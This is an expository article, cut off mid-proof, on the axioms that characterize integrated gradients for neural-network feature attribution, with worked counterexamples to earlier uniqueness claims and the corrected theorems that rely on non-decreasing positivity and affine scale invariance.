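# Axiom sets that single out integrated gradients

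## Integrated gradients and what it means for axioms to single out a method

Integrated gradients (IG) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model, usually a neural network. It takes the change in the model's output between a reference input, called the baseline, and the actual input, and divides that change among the input features. In an image classifier, the features are pixel intensities and the output is the score for one label, such as "dog", so IG produces a map of the pixels that raised or lowered that score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They defended it with axioms, which are properties that any reasonable method should have, and claimed that these axioms singled it out. Other researchers later refuted that claim with counterexamples and proved corrected versions of it.

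### The attribution problem and the IG formula

The model is a function F that maps n numerical features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) to one number. An attribution method takes F, an input x and a baseline x′, and returns one number for each feature, which stands for that feature's contribution to the difference F(x) − F(x′).

Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by pointing to how people assign blame. To hold a cause responsible for an outcome, we compare the outcome with what would have happened without the cause. A feature can't be directly left out of a network's input, so the baseline supplies a value that represents its absence. The usual baseline is a black image for images and, for text, a vector of zeros in place of each word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network). Some practitioners use the average of the training data instead.

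The choice of baseline can change IG's attributions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example F = x₁x₂ at the input (1,1). From the baseline (0,0), IG credits each feature with 1/2. From the baseline (1,0), only the second feature changes, and IG gives (0,1). Neither attribution is a mistake, since each explains the change from a different baseline. The uniqueness theorems for IG take the baseline as given and don't help in choosing one.

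An obvious way to measure contributions is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives ∂F/∂xᵢ at the input. It fails where the function has gone flat. The 2017 paper's example is a network with one feature, F(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z) is a standard component of neural networks. The output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays there. At the input x = 2 the derivative is 0, so the gradient gives the feature no credit, although the output has risen by 1 since the baseline x′ = 0. IG avoids the problem by collecting the derivative all the way from baseline to input:

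IGᵢ(x, x′, F) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( x′ + t(x − x′) ) dt

As t runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + t(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The integral is the average of the partial derivative along that line, and the factor in front is the change in the feature from baseline to input. In the ReLU example, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so its average is 1/2. The feature changes by 2, so the attribution is 2 × 1/2 = 1.

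The formula is older than its use on neural networks. It comes from the economic problem of cost sharing. In Moulin and Vohra's setup, each agent i demands a quantity xᵢ of some good, the demands together generate a joint cost C(x), and a method divides C(x) among the agents. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, match the model to the cost function, the features to the agents and the attributions to the cost shares. IG with a zero baseline is then the Aumann-Shapley method, which Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Much of the theory of IG applies theorems about the Aumann-Shapley method to networks. This requires care, because in cost sharing a larger demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, whereas increasing a feature can lower a network's score.

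### Other paths from baseline to input

Nothing in the idea of collecting derivatives requires a straight line. Let γ be any continuous, piecewise smooth path with γ(0) = x′ and γ(1) = x. The path method for γ gives feature i the attribution

Aᵢ(x, x′, F) = ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ( γ(t) ) · γᵢ′(t) dt,

where γᵢ′(t) is the speed at which the i-th coordinate moves. IG is the path method for the straight line. A path is monotone if no coordinate ever reverses direction on the way.

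*A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) defines an ensemble of path methods as a weighted average of path methods. The weights may depend on the input and the baseline but not on the model F. If they could depend on F, one could pick a convenient path for each model, and the definition would exclude very little.

The best-known ensemble is the Shapley value, which Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. Put the features in some order, start at the baseline, and switch them one at a time to their input values. Credit each feature with the change in output at its own switch. The Shapley value is the average credit over all n! orders. Each order traces a monotone path along the edges of the box whose opposite corners are x′ and x. Only one coordinate moves on each edge, so the integral of its partial derivative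 there is simply the change in F. This makes the Shapley value an equally weighted ensemble of n! path methods, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note. (Other versions of the Shapley value fill in a missing feature by averaging over data instead of using a baseline.)

### Four shared axioms

Four axioms recur throughout the literature, and IG satisfies each of them for a short reason.

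- Completeness: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′). By the chain rule the n integrands add up to the derivative of F along the path, and the integral of that derivative is the difference between the end values.
- Linearity: the attributions for aF + bG are a times those for F plus b times those for G. Derivatives and integrals both have this property.
- Dummy: a feature on which F does not depend gets zero. Its partial derivative is zero everywhere, so the integral is zero.
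- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions. The formula contains partial derivatives of F and nothing about weights or layers.

To prove completeness, the 2017 paper assumed only that F is continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that this is too weak. They prove completeness for Lipschitz functions, those whose steepness has a fixed upper limit, provided that F is also differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. Without this second condition, IG can be undefined. For example, the partial derivatives of max(x₁, x₂) exist nowhere on the line from (0,0) to (1,1), so IG is undefined for that path.

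In 2017, implementation invariance counted against rival methods such as DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. These methods pass scores backwards through a network using finite differences, for which the chain rule fails, so they can give different attributions for two implementations of the same function. But if an attribution method is defined as a rule that acts on the function F, invariance holds automatically, and only completeness, linearity and dummy restrict the choice of method.

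Dummy, completeness and linearity together determine the attributions for any model that is a sum of functions of single features. Suppose that F = f(x₁) + g(x₂). By dummy, feature 2 gets nothing for f, so by completeness feature 1 gets all of f(x₁) − f(x′₁). The same reasoning gives feature 2 all of g(x₂) − g(x′₂), and by linearity the attributions for F are the sums of those for f and g. Two methods that satisfy all three axioms can therefore disagree only where features interact.

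### An example on which the methods disagree

The function F = x₁²x₂ rises from 0 at the baseline (0,0) to 1 at the input (1,1). The question is how to divide this increase between x₁ and x₂.

On the straight line both features equal t. The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 2t², which integrates to 2/3. The partial derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁² = t², which integrates to 1/3. If we instead switch x₁ first, the output stays at 0 because x₂ is still 0, so x₂ gets the whole increase when it switches. In the opposite order, x₁ gets the whole increase. The Shapley value averages the two orders.

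| Method | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IG (straight line) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ first, then x₁ | 1 | 0 |

All four methods satisfy all four axioms. The short arguments above for IG don't depend on the path being straight, so they hold for every path method, and averaging preserves each property. Weighted averages of the two orders also produce every other split between (0,1) and (1,0), so the shared axioms allow a continuum of answers.

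Matching one number in the table does not make a method equivalent to IG, because a method must give attributions for every model. For example, an ensemble that puts weight 2/3 on the order that switches x₂ first and 1/3 on the other order gives (2/3, 1/3) on x₁²x₂, as IG does. The ensemble also gives (2/3, 1/3) on x₁x₂², because each order gives the same attributions for both functions, but IG gives (1/3, 2/3).

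IG and the Shapley value differ because they evaluate the model at different points. The Shapley value uses F only at the corners of the box, where x₁²x₂ has the same values as x₁x₂ because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, so it splits the credit evenly. IG uses the interior, where the exponent makes a difference. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by cutting each feature's move into m equal steps, computing the Shapley value with every step treated as a separate feature, and adding up the credit for each original feature. On x₁²x₂ this gives x₁ a share of (4m − 1)/(6m), which is 1/2 for m = 1, 7/12 for m = 2, 0.65 for m = 10 and 2/3 in the limit. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) relies on the more general fact that Shapley values on ever finer partitions converge to the Aumann-Shapley value.

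The theory concerns the integral itself, which gives the exact fractions. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend using 20 to 300 points. With their summation rule, 20 points on this example give about 0.72 and 0.36, which add up to 1.08 instead of 1. With 300 points the total is 1.005. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that any deviation from completeness equals the numerical integration error.

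### The parts of a uniqueness theorem

Choosing among these methods requires something beyond the four shared axioms. A uniqueness theorem, which economists call a characterization, states that exactly one method in a certain class, applied to the functions in a certain class, satisfies a certain list of axioms. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, contrast the logician's axiom, which is "obviously true", with the social choice theorist's, which is "obviously desirable". The axioms here are of the second kind, so someone has to argue for them, and a reader may reject the argument.

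It is usually easy to prove that the favoured method satisfies the axioms, and harder to prove that no other method does. Shapley's theorem is the model for such uniqueness proofs, and for two features the whole proof fits in a few lines. Suppose that each feature is either off (0) or on (1), and that F is 0 when both are off. Every such F has the form ax₁ + bx₂ + cx₁x₂ for some numbers a, b and c. With both features on, dummy and completeness assign a from the first term to feature 1 and b from the second to feature 2, as in the separable case. The features are interchangeable in the product x₁x₂, so a symmetry axiom, which gives interchangeable features equal credit, splits c evenly. By linearity, the attributions must be a + c/2 and b + c/2.

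If the features can take any value between 0 and 1, x₁²x₂ is no longer the same function as x₁x₂. It is not symmetric, so the proof has no rule for dividing it between x₁ and x₂. On this larger class of functions, any weighted average of IG and the Shapley value satisfies the four axioms of Shapley's theorem (completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry), so infinitely many methods do, as Sundararajan and Najmi observe.

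Widening the class of methods can have the same effect. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" (2017) claims that IG is unique among methods that use a single path, but acknowledges that the Shapley value also satisfies the same axioms once averages over paths are allowed. The paper compares the two on min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0,0) and input (1,3). IG gives all the credit to x₁, which is the smaller feature along the whole path, while the Shapley value gives 1/2 to each feature. The paper calls it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one result.

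Changing the list of axioms can change which method it singles out. Friedman and Moulin, in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, keep dummy and a form of linearity fixed and add other axioms in pairs. One pair yields the Aumann-Shapley method, and other pairs yield different methods. If there are too few axioms, many methods satisfy them all, and adding too many may rule out every method. An axiom can also be redundant, which is why Thomson (2001), in *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications*, discusses whether the axioms in a characterization are independent of one another. Thomson (2023), in *Characterizations and Impossibilities*, argues that the main purpose of such work is to learn what axioms imply together and where they conflict, not to characterize a particular rule.

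The 2017 paper argued for IG in two steps. It first claimed, citing a cost-sharing theorem by Eric Friedman, that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. It then claimed that IG is the only path method that also preserves symmetry. Both steps failed. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to functions that may decrease, and Lerma and Lucas found other paths that preserve symmetry. Sarpong and Commey's July 2026 survey still lists IG as the method that the 2017 axioms single out.

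## Non-negative attributions for non-decreasing functions

The first step of the 2017 argument for IG used Friedman's cost-sharing theorem to claim that only path methods satisfy the shared axioms. Two 2020 papers used cost-sharing theorems similarly. All three arguments are invalid because cost-sharing methods, by definition, never assign negative shares, whereas the three claims allow negative attributions. Lundstrom and colleagues identified this gap in 2022 and closed it by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity (NDP).

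### Friedman's theorem and how it works

In a cost-sharing problem, as Sundararajan and Najmi define it, the baseline is zero, no input is negative, and the function never falls when a feature increases. Friedman (2004), in *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing*, gave a direct proof that additive methods for such problems are sums of path methods. Additivity is the part of linearity that concerns sums. According to an earlier paper by Friedman, which gives the conditions in more detail, any method that is additive and satisfies dummy is a weighted average of path methods, possibly infinitely many, whose paths are monotone.

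The following sketch shows where the argument uses non-negative shares. For fixed demands x, if two cost functions have the same partial derivative with respect to x₁, they differ only by a function that doesn't involve x₁, and by the dummy axiom, agent 1's share of that difference is zero. Agent 1's share therefore depends only on ∂C/∂x₁. It is additive in this derivative, and non-negative when the derivative is never negative. Any such rule is a weighted sum, or integral, of the derivative's values at points between 0 and x, with non-negative weights.

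Completeness requires the weights of the different agents to together describe one unit of flow that starts at 0 and ends at x, with none created or lost in between. Because every weight is non-negative, the flow never moves downward in any coordinate, so it splits into monotone paths. If shares could be negative, parts of the flow could run backwards, and the split into monotone paths would no longer follow.

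### Three claims about models

Sundararajan and colleagues' 2017 paper gave a brief justification, observing that cost sharing is the attribution problem with the baseline fixed at zero. This addresses the baseline, but not the fact that a network's output can fall as a feature increases and its attributions can be negative. Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had been more careful in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, noting that negative attributions can make sense where negative cost shares do not, and writing only that they "suspect" Friedman's theorem has an analogue for attribution.

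Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, relied on the theorem to defend a new method, Blur IG. Its path runs from a completely blurred image to the sharp one, whereas IG with a black baseline gradually brightens the image. They claimed that only path methods satisfy dummy, linearity, completeness and affine scale invariance (ASI). ASI means that changing a feature's unit or zero point doesn't change the attributions. They then argued that blurring gives the best path for images.

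Sundararajan and Najmi tried to apply the whole theory of cost sharing to models at once. Their theorem states that if a method satisfies linearity and ASI, its attributions for any model with bounded derivatives are the difference between the cost shares in two cost-sharing problems. A uniqueness theorem from economics would then automatically apply to models, and Sundararajan and Najmi used this result to derive a uniqueness theorem for IG and another for the Shapley value.

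### The counterexamples

If "path method" means a method with a single path, the Shapley value is a counterexample to both the 2017 claim and the one by Xu and colleagues, because it satisfies all the axioms they list but no single path generates it. A more charitable reading follows Friedman and allows averages over monotone paths. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the claims fail on this reading too.

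Take F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0,0) and input (1,0), and follow the path (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (1,0). On the first segment, F stays at 0. On the second, x₁ rises and F goes from 0 to 1, so x₁ gets an attribution of 1. On the third, x₂ falls and F returns to 0, so x₂ gets −1. The attributions (1, −1) add up to the total change in F, which is 0, and the method satisfies linearity and dummy because every path method does. But no average over monotone paths can give this result, because x₂ is 0 at both endpoints, so it stays constant on every monotone path and its attribution is 0.

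A more natural method has the same fault as this contrived-looking path. Suppose an advertiser's spending is the number of clicks times the price per click, and the price rises from 1 to 2 while the clicks stay at 1. One could divide the old and new spending separately with the Aumann-Shapley method and subtract the old shares from the new ones. The old shares are 1/2 each and the new ones are 1 each, so half the increase is attributed to clicks although they did not change. Sun and Sundararajan rejected this approach because it treats the change as a path from the old values to zero and from there to the new ones. The coordinates reverse direction along that path.

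ASI does not exclude such paths. The second counterexample goes once around the unit square and then along the diagonal. The credits for F = x₁x₂², with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), are as follows.

| Segment | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0,0) to (1,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (1,0) to (1,1) | 0 | 1 |
| (1,1) to (0,1) | −1 | 0 |
| (0,1) to (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
| (0,0) to (1,1) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
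| Total | −2/3 | 5/3 |

For any other baseline and input, the method stretches the same path to fit the box between them. A change of units stretches the box and the path together, so the attributions stay the same and the method satisfies ASI. It still gives x₁ a negative attribution for a function that never decreases as x₁ increases on the unit square.

A model with one feature is enough to refute the theorem of Sundararajan and Najmi. The rule A(x, x′, F) = F(x′) − F(x) is linear in F, and it satisfies ASI because changing the feature's unit does not change the model's outputs. Yet it gives a negative number for every increasing cost function, and a cost share cannot be negative. Completeness would exclude this rule, which is IG with the sign reversed, but the five-segment path satisfies completeness and also breaks the theorem. For x₁x₂² with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), which is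 already a cost-sharing problem, that path gives an attribution of −2/3.

Blur IG is itself one of the excluded methods, because its path is not always monotone. When a bright pixel sits next to a black one, both are nearly black in the completely blurred image, because the light has spread over the whole picture. As the image sharpens, the black pixel first brightens with light from its neighbour and then darkens again. If the model multiplies the two intensities, the black pixel gets a negative attribution, since it brightens while its neighbour is still dim and darkens once its neighbour is bright. Blur IG also fails ASI, because a change of unit that doubles one pixel's value also doubles what blurring adds to the pixels around it. The claim that Xu and colleagues used to justify Blur IG therefore lists an axiom that the method does not satisfy.

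*IG2* (2024) introduces a path that follows gradients and still cites the earlier claims that path methods uniquely satisfy certain axioms. It checks completeness, dummy, implementation invariance and symmetry, but not linearity. The method may not satisfy linearity, because a path that depends on the model's gradients can differ between F, G and F + G.

### The missing axiom

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call a function F non-decreasing from x′ to x if its value never falls along any monotone path from x′ to x. Their definition of NDP requires every feature's attribution to be at least zero when F is non-decreasing from x′ to x.

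Whether a function counts as non-decreasing here depends on the direction of movement from the baseline x′ to the input x. If a feature x₁ goes from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the input, the function F = −x₁ is non-decreasing from x′ to x, even though it decreases as x₁ increases. The feature's attribution is 1, which is non-negative, as NDP requires.

With this axiom, the classification of methods becomes correct. For analytic functions, those that equal their Taylor series near every point, an attribution method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and NDP if and only if it is an ensemble of monotone path methods. (The theorem also extends to ReLU networks, with some conditions.)

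### The proof

One direction has a short proof. Suppose F is non-decreasing from x′ to x. On a monotone path, each feature's movement raises F or leaves it unchanged, so the integrand in the path formula is never negative. The attributions are therefore non-negative, and so are their averages over paths.

For the other direction, we start with a method that satisfies the four axioms, and fix one input and one baseline. We replace each feature by its distance from its baseline value, which shifts the baseline to zero and reflects any feature whose input value is below its baseline value. This only relabels the points of the box, so the method for F becomes a method for the relabelled function. Sundararajan and Najmi used ASI for this step because they wanted the original and relabelled problems to have equal attributions under one fixed rule. The repaired theorem doesn't need ASI, since an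 ensemble may use different weights for every pair of input and baseline.

Next, we make the function non-decreasing. The partial derivatives of an analytic function are bounded on the box, so for some number c, none of them is below −c. Then the function C = F + c(x₁ + … + xₙ) is non-decreasing in every feature. If F is not zero at the baseline, we also subtract its value there, which is harmless because, by the dummy axiom, a constant contributes nothing to any attribution.

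On non-decreasing functions, the method's attributions are non-negative by NDP and add up to the cost by completeness. Restricted to these functions, the method is therefore a cost-sharing method, so by Friedman's theorem it is a weighted average of monotone path methods. The weights are the same for all non-decreasing functions.

The last step removes the added term, c(x₁ + … + xₙ). This term is itself non-decreasing, so the same weighted average gives its attributions too. By linearity, the attributions for F are those for C minus those for the added term. Path methods are also linear, so the same average gives the attributions for F. Monotone paths stay monotone when the relabelling is undone, which completes the proof.

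The function F = x₁²x₂ − x₂, with baseline (0,0) and input (1,1), illustrates the method. Its partial derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁² − 1, which is negative over most of the square, so F is not a cost function. Adding x₂ gives the non-decreasing function x₁²x₂. If the attribution method divides the increase in x₁²x₂ into w for x₁ and 1 − w for x₂, with 0 ≤ w ≤ 1, then subtracting the attribution (0,1) for the function x₂ leaves (w, −w) for F. For IG, w = 2/3, and integrating the derivatives of F directly also gives (2/3, −2/3).

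Sundararajan and Najmi convert a function to a non-decreasing one in almost the same way, also by adding and subtracting a linear function. Their argument lacked the guarantee that a method's attributions on a cost-sharing problem are cost shares.

### Is the axiom reasonable?

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend NDP by arguing that if no feature lowers the output as it moves from its baseline value towards its input value, no feature should get a negative attribution. Suppose a loan model's score never falls when income, savings or years of employment rise, and an applicant exceeds the baseline on all three. An explanation that showed high income counting against the applicant would be wrong about the model.

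Few networks are non-decreasing in all their features, so NDP alone applies to few of them. Combined with dummy and linearity, it applies much more widely. Suppose F is non-decreasing from x′ to x in feature 1 only. Adding a large enough linear term in each of the other features makes the sum non-decreasing in every feature, so by NDP its attribution to feature 1 is non-negative. By dummy and linearity, the added terms do not change this attribution, so it is also non-negative for F.

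Sun and Sundararajan stated this one-feature version in 2011 as conditional nonnegativity. It requires that if a function is non-decreasing in a variable, the attribution to that variable cannot be negative when the variable increases or positive when it decreases. They included it to prevent attributions with "counterintuitive signs". Given completeness, linearity and dummy, it is equivalent to NDP, so the condition missing from the 2017 and 2020 claims had appeared in a paper by one of their authors.

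The same reasoning gives numerical bounds. Suppose that ∂F/∂x₁ lies between m and M everywhere in the box and that feature 1 increases. Then F − mx₁ is non-decreasing in x₁, so feature 1's attribution for it is at least zero. Its attribution for F is therefore at least m times the change in x₁ and, by a similar argument, at most M times that change. This means the credit per unit of change must lie within the model's range of slopes. For x₁x₂² on the unit square, the slope in x₁ is x₂², which lies between 0 and 1, but the five-segment path gives x₁ a credit of −2/3 for a change of 1. These bounds seem to be the best reason to accept NDP for input features. They also imply that a feature with the same value in baseline and input gets zero credit.

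Hidden neurons, the intermediate units of a network whose outputs feed the later layers, are a harder case. Conductance extends IG to measure how much each one contributed. As the input moves in a straight line from the baseline, the outputs of the hidden neurons trace a curve, and conductance integrates the partial derivatives of the later layers along that curve. This is a path method applied to the later layers, but the earlier layers determine the path, and it need not be monotone.

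For example, let a single input x go from 0 to 1. One neuron's output h₁ equals x. Another's output h₂ rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1/2, then falls back to 0 as x goes to 1, which a few ReLUs can produce. The later layers compute h₁h₂, which is non-decreasing in both neurons. Conductance gives h₁ a credit of 1/2 and h₂ a credit of −1/2. NDP and the shared axioms would require both credits to be zero, because h₂ starts and ends at 0 and so the total change in h₁h₂ is zero.

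Conductance is not obviously wrong here. As x moves, the output rises to 1/2 and then falls back to 0 because h₂ switches off. A monotone path from (0,0) to (1,0) would have to keep h₂ at 0 while h₁ rises, so it would pass through the state (1/2, 0). No input produces that state, since h₂ is 1 whenever h₁ is 1/2. Input features can be set independently, so a monotone path between inputs at least consists of inputs that one could feed to the model. For hidden neurons, NDP can force the method to evaluate the later layers on activations that never occur. The axiom is therefore much easier to defend for inputs than for hidden neurons, and a uniqueness theorem that relies on it does not settle how to extend IG to hidden neurons.

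### What the axioms allow without NDP and with it

Completeness, linearity and dummy, without NDP, allow ensembles that include non-monotone paths. The conjecture that they allow nothing else is still open. Friedman's theorem cannot settle it, because his representation depends on non-negative attributions.

Sun and Sundararajan's work supports the conjecture for multilinear functions, which are sums of terms that each contain any feature at most once, such as x₁x₂ + 3x₃. Their proof first shows that the axioms other than non-negativity allow exactly the weighted sums of the attributions obtained by switching the features in each possible order, where the weights sum to 1 but may be negative. The non-negativity condition then rules out negative weights. For example, the other axioms allow the attributions for x₁x₂ from (0,0) to (1,1) to be (w, 1 − w) for any number w, and non-negativity restricts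 w to the range from 0 to 1.

Combinations with negative weights also come from paths, because a negative weight corresponds to following a route backwards. A path that gives (2, −1), for instance, goes from (0,0) to (1,1) by raising x₂ first, which credits x₁ with 1. It returns to (0,0) by lowering x₂ first, which credits x₂ with −1, and then repeats the outward trip, which credits x₁ with another 1. Averages of such back-and-forth paths produce the fractional values. The conjecture therefore holds for multilinear functions, at least when every feature changes between baseline and input. It remains unproved for analytic functions in general.

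NDP rules out paths that move backward, but it does not narrow the choice among monotone paths. It still allows IG, the Shapley value, and every split of x₁²x₂ between (0,1) and (1,0). Single paths can produce nearly all of these splits. If x₁ = t and x₂ = tᵖ with p > 0, the credit to x₁ is 2/(2 + p). The straight line has p = 1 and gives 2/3, while the curve with p = 2 gives 1/2, which matches the Shapley value on this function. The credit tends to 1 as p shrinks to 0 and to 0 as p grows without bound.

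The weights of an ensemble may also depend on the input and the baseline, because each of the four axioms compares attributions only for a fixed input and baseline. A method could therefore use IG for one image and the Shapley value for the next, or change its path when someone records a temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius, and still satisfy all four axioms.

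## Unit changes and symmetry

The second step of the 2017 argument for IG used a symmetry axiom to single out the straight-line path, but Lerma and Lucas found other paths that also satisfy the axiom. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the argument by adding an axiom about units of measurement. Their theorem covers only methods that use a single path, and the result depends on this restriction as much as on the two axioms.

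### What symmetry requires of a path

Two features are symmetric in a model if swapping their values never changes the output. For example, x₁ and x₂ are symmetric in x₁x₂ but not in x₁²x₂. An attribution method is symmetry-preserving if two symmetric features get equal attributions whenever their values are equal in the input and equal in the baseline. This requirement is hard to object to, since nothing about such features could justify giving one more credit.

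Real networks rarely have two interchangeable inputs, but the symmetry axiom still restricts path methods because a path method uses the same path for every model, including symmetric ones. For example, suppose the model is x₁x₂, the baseline is (0,0) and the input is (1,1). The partial derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, so if x₁ is on the horizontal axis, the credit to x₁ is the area under the path and the credit to x₂ is the area above it. The path x₂ = x₁² gives 1/3 to x₁ and 2/3 to x₂, so it does not preserve symmetry. Lerma and Lucas prove more generally that if two features have equal baseline values and equal input values, a strictly monotone path preserves symmetry between them exactly when they stay equal along the whole path.

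The 2017 paper used essentially this argument for the baseline (0, …, 0) and the input (1, …, 1). All the features start at 0 and end at 1, so they must stay equal throughout, and the path is the diagonal of the unit cube. The paper claimed that the path is a straight line for every baseline and input, but its proof covers only this pair.

### Curved paths that preserve symmetry

The axiom does not apply to two features whose values differ in the input or in the baseline. A path can therefore be straight wherever the axiom applies and curved elsewhere. The first counterexample, by Lerma and Lucas, adds a quadratic term to the straight line between two points in the plane. This term is zero when the two features have equal baseline values and equal input values. They included a sign factor to keep the path monotone, but it does not always do so. On the path from (0,0) to (1,3), the first coordinate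 is 4t² − 3t, which falls below zero before rising to 1.

Another counterexample, from Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, is always monotone:

γᵢ(t) = x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²)

Features that change by the same amount have the same exponent, so two features with equal endpoints stay equal along the path, while features that change by different amounts move at different rates. From (0,0) to (1, 1/2), the exponents are 1 and 1/4, and the path is (t, t^(1/4)/2). For F = x₁²x₂, the credit to x₁ is the integral of ∂F/∂x₁ = 2x₁x₂ = t^(5/4) from t = 0 to t = 1, which is 4/9. The output rises by 1/2, so x₂ gets the remaining 1/18. IG gives 1/3 to x₁ and 1/6 to x₂.

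Some practical methods also use curved paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts its path to the model to remove noise from the attributions. The paper argues that such a path preserves symmetry if symmetric features have equal values at every point along it.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also tried a stronger symmetry axiom, which applies even when the two features have different values. If the features are symmetric in the model, swapping their values in both input and baseline must swap their attributions. This still does not single out IG. Their counterexample is a method that follows a straight line between every pair of endpoints except two. From (1,0) to (2,1) it raises x₁ first, and from (0,1) to (1,2) it raises x₂ first. For the model x₁x₂, these paths give attributions of (0,2) and (2,0), which are mirror images, as the axiom requires. IG gives (1/2, 3/2) and (3/2, 1/2). The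 stronger axiom relates the attributions for each pair of endpoints only to those for its mirror image, so it cannot extend the result for the unit cube to other boxes.

### Affine scale invariance

Affine scale invariance (ASI) provides that link. Let T replace one feature xᵢ by cxᵢ + d, where c is not zero, and leave the other features alone. ASI requires that

A(x, x′, F) = A(T(x), T(x′), F ∘ T⁻¹),

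where F ∘ T⁻¹ is the model that first undoes the conversion and then applies F.

Suppose F predicts electricity demand from several features, including temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and T converts this temperature to Celsius. Then F ∘ T⁻¹ takes a Celsius temperature, converts it to Fahrenheit and runs the original model. A baseline of 50 °F becomes 10 °C, and an input of 86 °F becomes 30 °C. ASI requires every feature's attribution to stay the same. IG satisfies this because the derivative per degree Celsius is 9/5 as large as the derivative per degree Fahrenheit, while the change in degrees is 5/9 as large.

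The formula needs the inverse. Sundararajan and Najmi use the same temperature example, but their printed formula wrongly swaps the two models. If we double the scale of a single feature, the printed formula equates the attribution for the model x/2 at input 1 with the attribution for the model x at input 2. With a baseline of zero, completeness makes these attributions 1/2 and 2.

For a path method, ASI fixes the shape of the path. Suppose that every feature changes between baseline and input. We can shift and rescale each feature so that the baseline becomes (0, …, 0) and the input becomes (1, …, 1). By ASI, the attributions for F are those for the rescaled model, which the method computes along some path p(t) on the unit cube. Undoing the rescaling turns this path into

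x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · pᵢ(t),

and by the chain rule, the integrals stay the same. The method therefore behaves as if it stretched one path on the unit cube to fit every box. Conversely, Sun and Sundararajan prove that stretching a fixed path always gives a method that satisfies ASI, and that averages of such methods satisfy it too.

The path with exponents fails this test. In the example above, the input was (1, 1/2). If we record x₂ in units half as large, the input becomes (1, 1) and the model becomes x₁²x₂/2. Both exponents are now 1, so the path is straight and the credits change from 4/9 and 1/18 to 1/3 and 1/6.

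A negative c reverses a feature's direction, as when someone records depth instead of height. Sun and Sundararajan state ASI only for positive c. This version does not force all paths to have the same shape. A method could satisfy it with straight paths when all features move in the same direction and curved paths when some rise and others fall. The method would still preserve symmetry, because features with equal endpoints move in the same direction.

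### How natural is the unit axiom?

The argument from units is strongest for tabular data. Sun and Sundararajan point out that basketball statistics give shooting accuracy as a percentage or as a fraction, and that advertisers quote costs per thousand or per million views. No one would want an explanation to depend on such conventions. It is weaker for images, where all pixels share a scale and nobody would convert the units of just one. (ASI changes one feature at a time, so it does not cover rotations of the coordinates, which mix features.)

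ASI also requires more than consistency between units. If someone uses Celsius throughout, it requires the same attributions for a rise from 10 to 30 °C as for a rise from 50 to 86 °C in a correspondingly stretched model, although these are different physical changes. A method designed to keep its path close to realistic data might reasonably use differently shaped paths for the two changes. It could still give the same attributions in Fahrenheit as in Celsius if it also converted the data. ASI rules out such a method because it assumes that attributions depend only on the model and the numerical values of the input and baseline.

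Some researchers do want paths that adapt. In *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, Salek and Enguehard (2025) argue that straight paths can produce flawed attributions. They treat the input space as curved and integrate along its geodesics, the curved-space counterparts of straight lines. Sarpong and Commey regard the path as a modelling choice that researchers should report along with the attributions.

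Conversely, one can object that ASI covers too few unit changes. Acidity can be recorded as a concentration or a pH value, and sound in watts or decibels. These conversions are not affine, but they are just as much a matter of convention, and IG's attributions depend on them. If we record u = x₁² instead of x₁, the model x₁²x₂ becomes ux₂, and IG's credits from (0,0) to (1,1) change from (2/3, 1/3) to (1/2, 1/2). The Shapley value gives (1/2, 1/2) both times because it uses only the model's values at the corners of the box. Sun and Sundararajan mention a stronger property, ordinal invariance, which covers every order-preserving change of scale.

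Anyone who uses ASI to argue for IG therefore needs a reason to require invariance under affine changes only. One possible reason is that IG evaluates the model at points such as the midpoint between baseline and input. The midpoint is defined only once we decide which steps on the scale count as equal, and only affine changes keep equal steps equal.

### The corrected theorem

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that a monotone path method that preserves symmetry and satisfies affine scale invariance (ASI) must be integrated gradients (IG). Their theorem covers analytic functions and ReLU networks, wherever IG is defined.

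1. Features that do not change stay constant on a monotone path and get zero, as they do under IG. If only one feature changes, completeness gives it the whole change in output, again as under IG. If two or more change, ASI lets us shift and rescale them so that each goes from 0 to 1.

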